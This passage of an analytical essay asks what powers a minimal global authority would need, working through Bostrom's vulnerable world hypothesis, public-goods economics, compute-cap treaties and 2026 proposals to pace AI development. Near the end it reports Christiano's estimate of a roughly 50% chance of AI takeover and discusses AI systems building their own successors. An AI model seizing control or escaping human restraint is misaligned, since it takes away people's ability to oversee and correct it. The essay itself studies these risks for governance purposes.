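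In a **Type-2b** vulnerability ("worse global warming"), many actors each do a little damage that adds up to devastation. Bostrom suspects that if a harmful practice saved each person a small share of their income, perhaps less than 1 per cent, half the world would adopt it. Because the damage takes time to build up, a singleton could punish polluters afterwards and would not have to catch everybody in advance. It could also tolerate some evasion.

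**Type-0 ("surprising strangelets").** Some technology carries a hidden risk, so even perfectly coordinated people would go ahead with it. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had misjudged one of the ingredients. A singleton with all six powers could make a mistake like this as easily as anybody else. The useful power would be to forbid an experiment until somebody had checked the calculations, but the singleton would have to see a reason to use it.

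So "blocking weapons of mass destruction" may require watching a few governments, watching everybody, or both, depending on the weapon. If one person with a germ could kill billions, a single country that refused to police its laboratories would endanger all the others, and the singleton would have to force it to act.

Bostrom's paper offers some support for a minimal singleton. He stresses that his argument favours only the ability to solve coordination problems where failure would devastate civilisation. The argument gives no reason to make states cooperate on many lesser matters, or to police behaviour that only some people dislike.

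However, if Bostrom is right about timing, a singleton might have to acquire a power long before any function required its use. A blogger might explain how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon, leaving hours or days to respond, but a surveillance system takes years to build. Bostrom admits that a dormant system could still fall into the wrong hands, and he suggests designs in which several independent parties must consent before it operates.

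### Objections to the hypothesis

A commenter on the EA Forum essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out that Bostrom's claim about the need for mass surveillance is conditional on a biological weapon that a single person could use to kill billions. He does not claim that any such weapon is coming. People sometimes overlook this when they criticise him.

Robin Hanson raised a more direct doubt in a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in the technology industry were saying that small groups could do more and more damage, but he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He later added a remark by the futures researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked at measures of weapons' deadliness. Sandberg found that the deadliest weapons had become far deadlier, but that a nuclear bomb and an AK-47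 rifle were about equally deadly per dollar, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

This is a good reason not to assume that easy mass destruction is approaching. It is weaker evidence that mass destruction will never become easy, since a single discovery could break the pattern. Hanson also thinks that policy based on extreme cases tends to go badly, and that anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government should look for unfamiliar harms too. Bostrom says almost nothing about the harms because he considers them already well known.

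In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to the urn metaphor. He argues that new technologies grow out of older ones and are not random draws, so researchers could map the possible ones in advance and find the dangerous branches. Such a map would replace some surveillance, but it is unclear who would decide which technologies are dangerous, and a terrorist could use the map.

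Ćirković also thinks that totalitarian rule creates people who want to destroy the world. His example is a character in a Chinese novel who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father. If he is right, an oppressive singleton would increase the danger it was policing, though by Bostrom's reckoning the effect might be modest. Nobody knows whether a given catastrophe would take one willing person or ten thousand, so Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing people would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. By the same reasoning, doubling the number would raise the risk by a similar amount, which still counts against repression as a way to gain safety.

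David Manheim (2020) proposes a fifth kind of vulnerability, one that needs no black ball. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, he argues that ordinary useful technologies come to depend on one another until a single failure can spread through all of them. A modern farm may need satellites, specialised chips and remote servers. If a system needs every one of fifty parts, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the system has about a 39 per cent chance of failing. None of the parts is dangerous on its own, so a singleton would have nothing obvious to forbid. It could require spare capacity and backups, but that would mean regulating farms, power grids and software, which few people would call narrow.

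In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) raise the objection most relevant to mandates. They distinguish threats, which have a direct and looming cause, from risks, which concern the conditions that might make future harm possible. Governments traditionally take exceptional measures against threats. Once they treat risks the same way, they can justify such measures against almost anything that might contribute to a disaster. Whoever defines the risk, and the humanity in need of protection, also gains power, and Hobson and Corry fear that a few dominant states would pursue their own interests in humanity's name.

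This danger is greatest when people define a function by a very general harm. A mandate to "prevent existential risk" could authorise a singleton to supervise schools, on the theory that bad education produces fanatics, while a mandate to "destroy all stocks of smallpox" could not. But a singleton with only such narrow mandates would have no authority over a new germ until somebody amended its list of functions, and in Bostrom's worst cases there might be only a few days to do that.

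## Which global problems need a central authority

The table of functions shows what powers a singleton would need to perform each one. Some functions may not need a singleton, because states can agree on them by treaty or a single state can perform them alone. The economics of global public goods helps identify these functions. A global public good is a benefit, such as a stable climate, that nobody in the world can be excluded from and that one person's use does not reduce for others.

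### Free riding

Suppose, with invented figures, that each billion dollars spent on cutting a pollutant brings each of 195 states a benefit worth 100 million. If every state spends a billion, each gains 19.5 billion, or 18.5 billion after its own spending. But a state that spends nothing while the others pay gains 19.4 billion. Each state does better by leaving the work to the rest, which economists call free riding. If they all do this, they all end up worse off, as with the two nuclear rivals.

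A government overcomes free riding at home with taxes and laws, but nobody can tax or command states. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett concludes that arrangements between states have to be self-enforcing.

A singleton may not need to supply every global public good, because the temptation to free-ride depends on how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had usually assumed that the total was the sum of everyone's contributions. Sometimes the total equals the smallest contribution. If landowners on a low island each build a stretch of dyke, the lowest stretch determines whether they all flood. In other cases only the largest contribution counts.

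In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett builds on these distinctions. He discusses single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts (Hirshleifer's sum), and adds mutual restraint, where states agree on what not to do, and coordination, where they agree on a common standard.

The typology is useful only for benefits that nearly everyone wants. Barrett also counts the protection of human rights as a global public good, because people suffer when they know that others are being abused. In a review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) replies that, by this reasoning, covering up a massacre might spare people that suffering as well as preventing it would, and more cheaply. If he is right, a singleton that secured basic rights would need a moral justification, because the economics of public goods would not provide one.

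### One capable country

A giant asteroid heading for Earth would threaten everyone, but one country could deflect it for everybody's benefit. Barrett's condition for a single best effort is that the country that gains most would gain more than the whole cost. That country will then probably act even if nobody else pays. In 2022 the American space agency NASA, without needing a world authority, crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

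The system fails when the people in danger are poor. The United States developed polio vaccines for its own children, and the rest of the world then used them. Diseases that occur only in poor tropical countries attract much less research, because no rich country gains enough to pay for it. Aid or a shared fund can finance the missing research.

Large countries also tend to pay more when several countries have to contribute. Barrett cites the economists Hirofumi Shimizu and Todd Sandler, who found that richer countries pay a disproportionate share of the cost of UN peacekeeping.

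Asteroid defence does raise one problem that money cannot solve. The astronomer Carl Sagan pointed out that a country that can push asteroids away from Earth may also be able to push one towards it. The defence itself needs no central authority, but states may want an agreement about who controls the equipment.

### Standards that enforce themselves

Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 without being forced to. Its neighbours already drove on the right, and switching reduced accidents. Air traffic needs more deliberate coordination, so a UN agency sets rules on which languages pilots and controllers must speak. An airline that ignored these rules would mainly endanger its own planes.

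States can also choose a standard because it makes cheating harder. Tankers used to fill their empty oil tanks with seawater for the return journey and then flush the oily water into the sea. States began negotiating limits on these discharges in the 1920s, but inspectors could not watch every ship at sea. In the 1970s a new agreement required separate tanks for seawater, which any port official could check. Ports could turn away ships without them, so shipowners had good reason to build ships with them. By late 2003 the agreement covered almost 97 per cent of the world's shipping tonnage, and Barrett describes compliance with the tank rule as perfect.

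These problems need an office to write down the rules, but not a central authority to govern. The main danger is that everyone settles on a poor standard that nobody can change alone.

### Emissions and the ozone layer

Cutting greenhouse gases is an aggregate effort, since it doesn't matter where the cuts happen. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits for 38 wealthy countries, and Anomaly notes that this left more than 150 others free to benefit without making cuts themselves. The United States never ratified it. Cuts in one country can also push polluting industries into another. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* quotes a judgement that Kyoto was "a largely ineffective treaty", and global emissions have risen since.

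The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did much better with a similar problem. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The American government forecast that the world would lose 15.7 per cent of its ozone by 2050 without controls, 10.3 per cent if the United States alone made the cuts in the treaty, and 1.9 per cent if all the parties did.

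The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs and products containing them between members and outsiders. Suppose that staying out saves a country 10 units but loses it 0.1 units of trade for every member. Staying out is worthwhile when the treaty has 50 members, but with 150 the country loses 15 units of trade and does better to join. The treaty took effect only once at least 11 countries, using two-thirds of the world's CFCs, had ratified it, so the early members did not have to act alone.

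The threat was credible because members had their own reason to carry it out. Without the trade rules, CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty. From 1990, rich members also paid poorer ones for the extra costs of complying. Every UN member eventually ratified the treaty, and according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, the global phase-out of CFCs was complete by 2010.

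Similar trade measures have failed elsewhere. The commission that manages Atlantic tuna threatened trade restrictions on countries that undermined its quotas, but it had only about 35 members, so those countries could sell their fish to non-members.

The Montreal Protocol was also an easy case. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* mentions the substitutes for CFCs, the scientific consensus and the fact that some influential states had reason to act alone. The American government estimated that the United States would gain 65 times what it spent even if no other country made cuts. Anomaly adds that replacing fossil fuels costs far more than replacing CFCs. Even so, *Earth stewardship* describes a similar arrangement that the economist William Nordhaus has proposed for the climate, in which countries that cut emissions would give each other trade benefits and deny them to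 the rest.

Aggregate efforts can also succeed despite some cheating. In 2018 scientists found that somebody was making a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell, and the cheating appears to have delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. A treaty can be enough for problems like this if countries that stay out of it lose more than they save.

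### Giving up a weapon

Trade penalties deter less when a country hopes to gain a decisive military advantage by cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, then secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme, which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does have inspectors, but it has not stopped every country that wanted nuclear weapons from building them.

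Whether mutual restraint needs an enforcer depends on whether others can discover a breach and respond in time. A country that secretly stores anthrax is dangerous, but its enemies can still retaliate with other weapons. If a hidden breach could let one state disarm all the others, or kill most of humanity, punishment would come too late.

Restraint is easier when few countries are involved. Barrett gives the example of the United States and Canada, which share the Great Lakes. If one resumed polluting, the other would have good reason to do the same, so each believes the other's threat. In an agreement with 150 members, resuming pollution to punish one cheat would hurt all the other members, so the cheat may expect them not to retaliate.

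### Every last country

Smallpox eradication is the standard example of a weakest-link problem, because one infected country could have reinfected the others. In 1967 the disease still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

Barrett estimates that the benefit to the world of eradicating smallpox was 459 times the cost, but his cost figure includes only about 98 million dollars of international aid. He reports that the poor countries where smallpox remained paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it there. Including their spending probably brings the ratio nearer to 150 to one, which is still very high. Yet rich countries gave reluctantly, and the campaign nearly failed.

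Weakest-link problems favour cooperation in one respect, because nobody can free-ride on a neighbour's higher dyke. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that participants free-rode least under a weakest-link rule and most under a best-shot rule. The last country with smallpox also had a strong incentive to eradicate the disease, because it could then stop vaccinating.

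Universal compliance is unlikely even when each state will probably comply. If each of 195 states complies independently with a probability of 95 per cent, the chance that all of them comply is 0.95^195, or about 1 in 22,000. For a 90 per cent chance that all comply, each state must comply with a probability of about 99.95 per cent.

The smallpox campaign succeeded despite this arithmetic because states that failed could try again. If each state that fails gets a second attempt with the same 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that every state has succeeded rises to about 61 per cent. After a third attempt it is about 98 per cent. Persistence and money can therefore replace compulsion when failure only causes delay.

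Some failures also have causes other than refusal. The preface to the task force's collection suggests that eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's civil war, a conflict in which the World Health Organization had no authority to intervene. A singleton could perhaps have stopped the fighting, but it could not have made a collapsed health service work by punishing it.

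If the first failure would kill billions, there is no second chance, and the case for an enforcer that nobody can refuse is much stronger. Putting the same officials under a single authority does not by itself improve the odds, so the enforcer has to add an independent check. If states fail 5 per cent of the time and its inspectors correct 99 per cent of those failures in time, the rate of uncorrected failure falls to 0.05 per cent, which is just enough to meet the 90 per cent target. The inspectors must be able to enter the countries least willing to admit them, which a treaty that members can leave does not guarantee.

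### Engineered pandemics and AI safety

Barrett describes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link problem, because germs released in one country could reach all the others. Each country gets only a fraction of the benefit of its own precautions and cannot rely on other countries' precautions. He therefore expects governments to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage to themselves, for instance by stockpiling vaccines.

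*Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) presents pandemics more as a coordination problem. During COVID-19, regions acted separately and focused on the short term, and the paper proposes AI systems that help policymakers plan together. Better planning could help once an outbreak has begun, when most governments want to stop the disease. It would do little to stop a government from hiding a laboratory, or a small group from ordering dangerous DNA from the least careful supplier. Preventing an engineered pandemic that could kill billions is probably the clearest case for an authority that can enforce its rules on everyone.

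A speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) gives another reason to expect too little spending on extinction risks. Most of the people who would benefit have not been born, so they cannot pay or vote. A singleton would not automatically correct this, because a world government elected by living people could neglect future generations just as national governments do.

AI safety is harder to classify. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) divide it among three types of public good in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They treat shared safety standards as an aggregate effort that needs broad participation, since developers might otherwise move to countries with lighter rules. Basic monitoring is a weakest link, because an unsafe system built anywhere could harm people everywhere. A breakthrough in proving that software behaves as intended would be a single best effort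 that everyone could use. But they warn that safety research often makes AI more capable too, so governments may not want to share it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic about sharing some of this work. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety. If AI safety were mostly a matter of sharing safety knowledge, it would need no central authority.

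Economic models of the race to build advanced AI support mutual restraint instead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models companies that divide their computing power among research, customers and safety. When a rule makes every company devote 25 per cent to safety, they put all the rest into research, which raises its share from 50 to 75 per cent. The risk of catastrophe falls, but only to 53.6 per cent. When safety work is more productive, the faster race still cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they suggest that a safety standard would achieve less than its drafters expected unless it also limited speed.

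*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines whether two companies could slow down without a government, and finds that it depends on how dangerous the technology is. When the rate of danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, and companies that start level cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown if each responds only to the current state of the race. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more sceptical, claiming that companies cannot make credible promises about safety without outside enforcement.

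The outside enforcer need not be global. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a certain number of competitors, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Mergers, limits on resources or binding commitments help in some conditions. A national government could impose these if all the leading companies were in one country. If they were in two, the governments would need an agreement that each could verify, which is a problem of restraint between a few parties.

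That would not cover developers elsewhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the middle position that countries do not need identical rules but must attend to the gaps that cross-border development and use create. How much authority this requires depends on whether a system built in such a gap could cause a global disaster.

### When the type changes

Technology can move a problem from one type to another. On Hirshleifer's island, a landowner who could cheaply build a wall around his own house would no longer depend on the lowest dyke. The air filters and vaccines that Buterin favours might likewise let people protect themselves from engineered germs. Cheaper technology could also make a problem harder. If only a handful of companies can afford to train the most dangerous AI systems, a few governments can agree to restrain them, but if thousands of groups could train such systems,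 this would become a weakest-link problem with far more than 195 links.

As with nuclear weapons, the answer also depends on how many failures people will tolerate. If each of 195 states again complies with a probability of 0.95, about ten are likely to fail to comply. Without any improvement in compliance, a world that can withstand up to fifteen failures will get through about 96 per cent of the time, while one that can withstand none will almost certainly fail.

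This weakens any claim that a problem by its nature needs a singleton. People can sometimes choose the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, which may restrict freedom much less than preventing every failure would. For problems like smallpox, people can make that choice after seeing how bad the failures are, but for a germ or an AI system that might kill nearly everyone, they would have to choose before seeing such a failure.

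## Whether preventing rival powers means capping compute, wealth and growth

Preventing rival powers could affect almost anyone, whereas a weapons ban affects only the people who would build or keep the weapon, because an agent can become a rival without committing any offence. A region, a company or a population of digital minds (minds that run on computers) might grow faster than the singleton until the singleton could no longer overrule it. To prevent this, the singleton might need capability caps, which are enforced limits on others' computing power, wealth, weaponry or growth. If it needs all of these caps, it will end up managing much of the world's economy and will hardly be minimal.

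### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the singleton starts with L times the rival's capability. The singleton's capability grows at a rate s and the rival's at a rate r, both compounded continuously, and the rival becomes dangerous when it reaches a fraction q of the singleton's capability. After t years, the rival's capability as a fraction of the singleton's is e^((r−s)t)/L. Setting this equal to q and solving for t gives the time left:

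t = ln(qL) / (r − s)

If the singleton starts 100 times ahead and doubles its capability every two years, while the rival doubles every year, the rival's growth rate r is about 0.69 and the singleton's growth rate s is about 0.35. A rival that must match the singleton's capability to be dangerous (q = 1) needs about 13 years. A rival that needs only a tenth of that capability (q = 0.1) takes under 7. The shorter time may be more realistic, since an attacker needs only one weak point in everything the defender has to protect.

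A bigger lead helps little, because the time a rival needs to catch up grows only with the logarithm of the lead. Starting 1,000 times ahead instead of 100 times adds less than seven years. Ten equal rivals that pooled their capability would shorten the catch-up time by the same amount, so the singleton would have to monitor alliances as well as single rivals.

AI is currently growing much faster than in this example. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines three yearly trends: computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Their product is about 11, which the paper rounds down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". A rival that kept up this pace would erase a hundredfold lead in two years if the singleton stood still.

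The model's main simplification is to treat capability as a single number, but a region could be far ahead of the singleton in films and medicine without threatening it. Bostrom suggests that an agency with a decisive lead could use it to stop others catching up "especially in technological areas essential for its security". If there are few such areas, the singleton might need to cap only those.

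### What it costs to keep the lead

The formula leaves the singleton three options, which are to slow the rival, to outgrow it, or to raise q.

Slowing the rival is the most direct option. If the rival in the example could double only every eighteen months, it would take 40 years to catch up instead of 13, and if it could double only every two years, it would never catch up. But the singleton would have to know how fast everyone was growing and hold back whoever was growing fastest, which would probably be the most inventive or best-run society on Earth.

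Outgrowing the rival requires no limits on anyone else. The singleton would invest enough to match its fastest competitor, so it might have to own a large and perhaps rising share of the world's laboratories, factories and data centres. It would also hold more of the unused capability that makes people nervous about singletons. It could invest less if it copied other people's inventions, since each one would then speed up its own growth too, but it would need access to everyone's technical secrets. The consultants of 1946 wanted the atomic Authority to have a similar power.

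Raising q means improving defences, such as the vaccines and secure software Buterin favours, so that a rival needs more capability before it is dangerous. This interferes least with other people. But a one-off improvement only delays the rival, and in the example doubling q adds just two years. Defences that keep improving delay it for longer. If q started at 0.1 and rose by 20 per cent every year, the rival would need 14 years instead of under 7. Nobody can guarantee such steady improvement, though, and a new weapon could suddenly lower q.

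A sensible singleton would combine the three. The more it can rely on defence and its own growth, the less it has to restrain others, so the case for a minimal singleton depends on finding a restraint that slows dangerous growth and little else. Capping compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, is the most popular candidate.

### A treaty that caps compute

Uranium made the atomic Authority possible because it was scarce and essential. Advanced AI chips are similar. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors they contain, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains draft text for a moratorium based on limiting compute.

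The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress, possibly for decades, towards AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task.

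The draft measures training, the process that creates or changes an AI model, by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. States would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. They would also ban further training of an existing model if it takes more than 10^23 operations, because many powerful models are already public and nobody can recall them. Permitted runs above 10^22 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would be free of oversight.

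Enforcing these limits requires knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. At a realistic speed, the 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone could therefore use an unmonitored cluster for small training runs, but breaking the ban with one would be very slow.

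The coalition would also track new chips from the factory, approve transfers in advance and monitor how declared chips were used, if necessary with cameras and remote off switches. States outside the agreement would find it hard to buy chips. Enforcement would start with sanctions. As a last resort, states could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres, but not to annex territory or change a government.

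Scher and colleagues write that their arrangement "centralizes only those few functions which must be centralized". It is not quite a singleton, since the United States and China would each have a veto. Surprise inspections would need both countries' consent, so either could refuse one on its own territory. If one cheated openly, the other could respond only with sabotage or war, as under the deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. A singleton with the same functions could inspect without either country's consent.

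Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects halts of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and companies can build AI safely. The worry about authoritarian states has less force against a treaty that also binds China, unless China could cheat. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and prefers this to capping compute. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit capability, but they point out that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

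Others worry about the effect on small companies. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, objected to a threshold of 10^25 operations that he said Anthropic was lobbying for in Congress. Sacks argued that it would burden start-ups that only adapt somebody else's model. The treaty's lower thresholds would catch even more of them. Its drafters could reply that the number of firms affected does not matter, because they want to stop an activity rather than regulate an industry.

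The draft also raises the fear that a body able to track chips and researchers could serve a dictatorship. Scher and colleagues answer that the present race is worse, since it may leave one to ten people in control of superhuman AI. That is a reason to prefer the draft to an unrestrained race, but not to milder regulation.

### Why a fixed cap leaks

A cap on training operations limits developers to a fixed level of capability only while methods stay the same, because better algorithms and data let them train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If the number of operations needed falls threefold a year, then after five years a run at the legal limit can produce a model that would have taken 3^5, or 243, times as many operations with the original methods.

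The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives its result more exactly: across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Estimates of more recent progress are often higher. *From AGI to ASI* cites one of about sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60. Small differences in the yearly rate compound into very large ones:

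| Estimate | Yearly gain | Value of a fixed cap after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, low end | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 2.7 times | 140 times |
| Rounded figure in the treaty draft | 3 times | 243 times |
| Ho and colleagues, high end | 6.3 times | 10,000 times |
| *The Closing Window*, high end | 60 times | 780 million times |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, but this adds little because the report also relies on a 2024 study and its range almost matches the one Ho and colleagues found. Direct comparisons of individual models are no more precise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds yearly capability gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units at a fixed training budget, a sixteenfold spread. A threefold yearly gain would make a fixed compute cap 243 times looser in five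 years. That figure is not a forecast, but even the lowest estimate would make the cap about 18 times looser.

Leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, according to OhmyNews. The treaty's limit of 10^24 is a thousand times lower. If the required operations fell threefold each year, developers could match today's leading models within the limit after about six years. If they fell sixfold each year, it would take about four. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the required operations 7.2-fold on its own, and they warn that such a jump might come with little notice.

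The coalition could not keep lowering the limits for long. After five years of threefold annual gains, the limit of 10^24 would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21, which is below the level at which the draft starts monitoring anything. The limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about a fifteenth of one chip, less than a good gaming card provides. *The Closing Window* concludes that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

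Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research that would weaken the cap on compute. The treaty would limit work on more efficient training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on better chips and ways of making them. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specific applications would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and track their employment, and American and Chinese auditors would work inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get protection and asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so the burden would fall mainly on a small group. Even so, the treaty would restrict what people may study as well as the machines they use. With present technology, any lasting cap on compute seems to require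 control over research.

How quickly the leak would grow under a cap is uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence, partly extrapolated, that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. Both innovations help more at larger scales. If most progress is like this, a cap would slow the leak as well as limit the size of models, and the research ban could be looser. But the evidence comes from a period when budgets were growing about fourfold a year. Researchers confined to small budgets might look harder for methods that work well at small scale.

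The leak is also a smaller problem for protecting a singleton's supremacy than for preventing a particular disaster. If the singleton has a thousand times as much compute as anyone else may own, and everyone uses the same algorithms, then better algorithms help both sides and the singleton's lead stays at a thousand. But a model able to design a plague is dangerous however powerful the singleton's own models are. The treaty faces only the problem of preventing disaster, since nobody, including the coalition, would be training large models. A singleton that did train them could tolerate more of a leak, but it would be taking the risk that the treaty exists to avoid.

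### Whether wealth needs a cap too

Compute is only one source of power, and a state with enough money could buy or invent others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the country leading in AI could dominate the world through economic growth alone.

At present, countries' economies grow roughly exponentially, so two that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. AI that could do all human work might change this, because a country could use its output to create more AI workers, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger. Suppose two economies have 60 and 40 per cent of world output, and each grows at a rate proportional to its size, initially 6 and 4 per cent a year. Under this assumption, the larger one's output would approach infinity after about 17 years, by which time the smaller one's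 would only have tripled. Real growth would hit physical limits first, but by then the smaller economy could be insignificant by comparison.

If other countries trade freely with one another, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can pull away from them. The United States produces about a quarter, so the other three-quarters would outgrow it if they traded freely. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly pass half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

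The strongest objection is that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to make each discovery, while others can buy its products and take them apart, train their models on its models' answers, or spy. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to German factories, which would then build the new robots in Germany. Forethought therefore expects that a country could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disagrees, arguing that once AIs do the research, few humans will know secrets worth stealing, and that AIs may be much easier to stop from leaking. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow everybody else if it had a head start of years (or perhaps months) and nobody attacked or embargoed it.

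A company would find this harder. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about 400 trillion dollars' worth. Starting with one trillion, it would have to double its capital every month for nine months. Forethought estimates that doubling would take about a year just after AI matches human workers. At that rate the company would need nearly nine years, long enough for competitors or governments to respond. A later note in the post calls faster doubling more plausible if AI has by then improved itself well beyond the level of human workers. Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026, the largest in history, raised 81.3 billion dollars, about a twelfth of the company's assumed starting capital, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

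None of this shows that a singleton would have to limit wealth as such. A rich region is a rival only if it can turn its wealth into something that threatens the singleton. The United States took several years to convert its industry to war production in the 1940s, and the shipyards were easy to see. If conversion stays slow and visible, the singleton can monitor weapons production instead of limiting wealth. If automated factories could switch from making cars to making drones in a week, the singleton might have to act before the region started making weapons. Whether a singleton must limit wealth therefore depends mainly on how quickly it can respond compared with how quickly a region can convert, and nobody knows how fast either will be.

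A singleton that did have to act early could take a milder step than confiscating wealth. It could forbid anyone to monopolise a general-purpose technology, much as competition authorities now break up or regulate monopolies, because copying stops one economy from pulling away. That would still be a large role in the economy, though less drastic than limiting growth. But it would work against the cap on compute, because the spread of knowledge that keeps one country from getting too far ahead also gives everyone better algorithms, which makes the cap lose its effect faster. A singleton might have to force companies to share the technology for making robots while forbidding them to share methods for training AI. It would have to decide which rule applied to each invention, and in a world run by AI most inventions would probably fall partly under both.

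The other route to dominance in Forethought's account is taking unclaimed resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took the rest could make a temporary lead permanent. A cap on wealth would therefore have to cover resources in space to work in the long run.

### Calls to pace AI in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. This is a request for less than a cap. The signatories wanted the option to slow down, because every company and country is under pressure not to do so alone, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

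"Pacing" soon came to cover several proposals. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when AIs above a given capability level are developed within a jurisdiction, and suggests it may be good to start with domestic rules instead of waiting for an international agreement. The think tank IFP stresses that slowing AI could delay cures and economic growth. It proposes an if-then rule, under which companies would move resources away from automated AI research only if that research crossed a threshold of severe risk.

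In a series of lectures in November, Christiano (2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) said that AI may speed up AI research enormously within a year or two, that developers should probably slow down now, and that building AI as fast as possible would carry about a 50% chance of an AI takeover.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposes an American law that would include a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to create the next one, except for safety work. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation takes six months and quadruples capability, so capability grows sixteenfold a year. A three-month pause between generations would cut this to about sixfold, and a two-month pause to eightfold. Other research would continue during the wait, so the real effect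 would be smaller. In the growth model, such a law lowers r without capping anything, so it doesn't require counting operations and doesn't leak in the same way.

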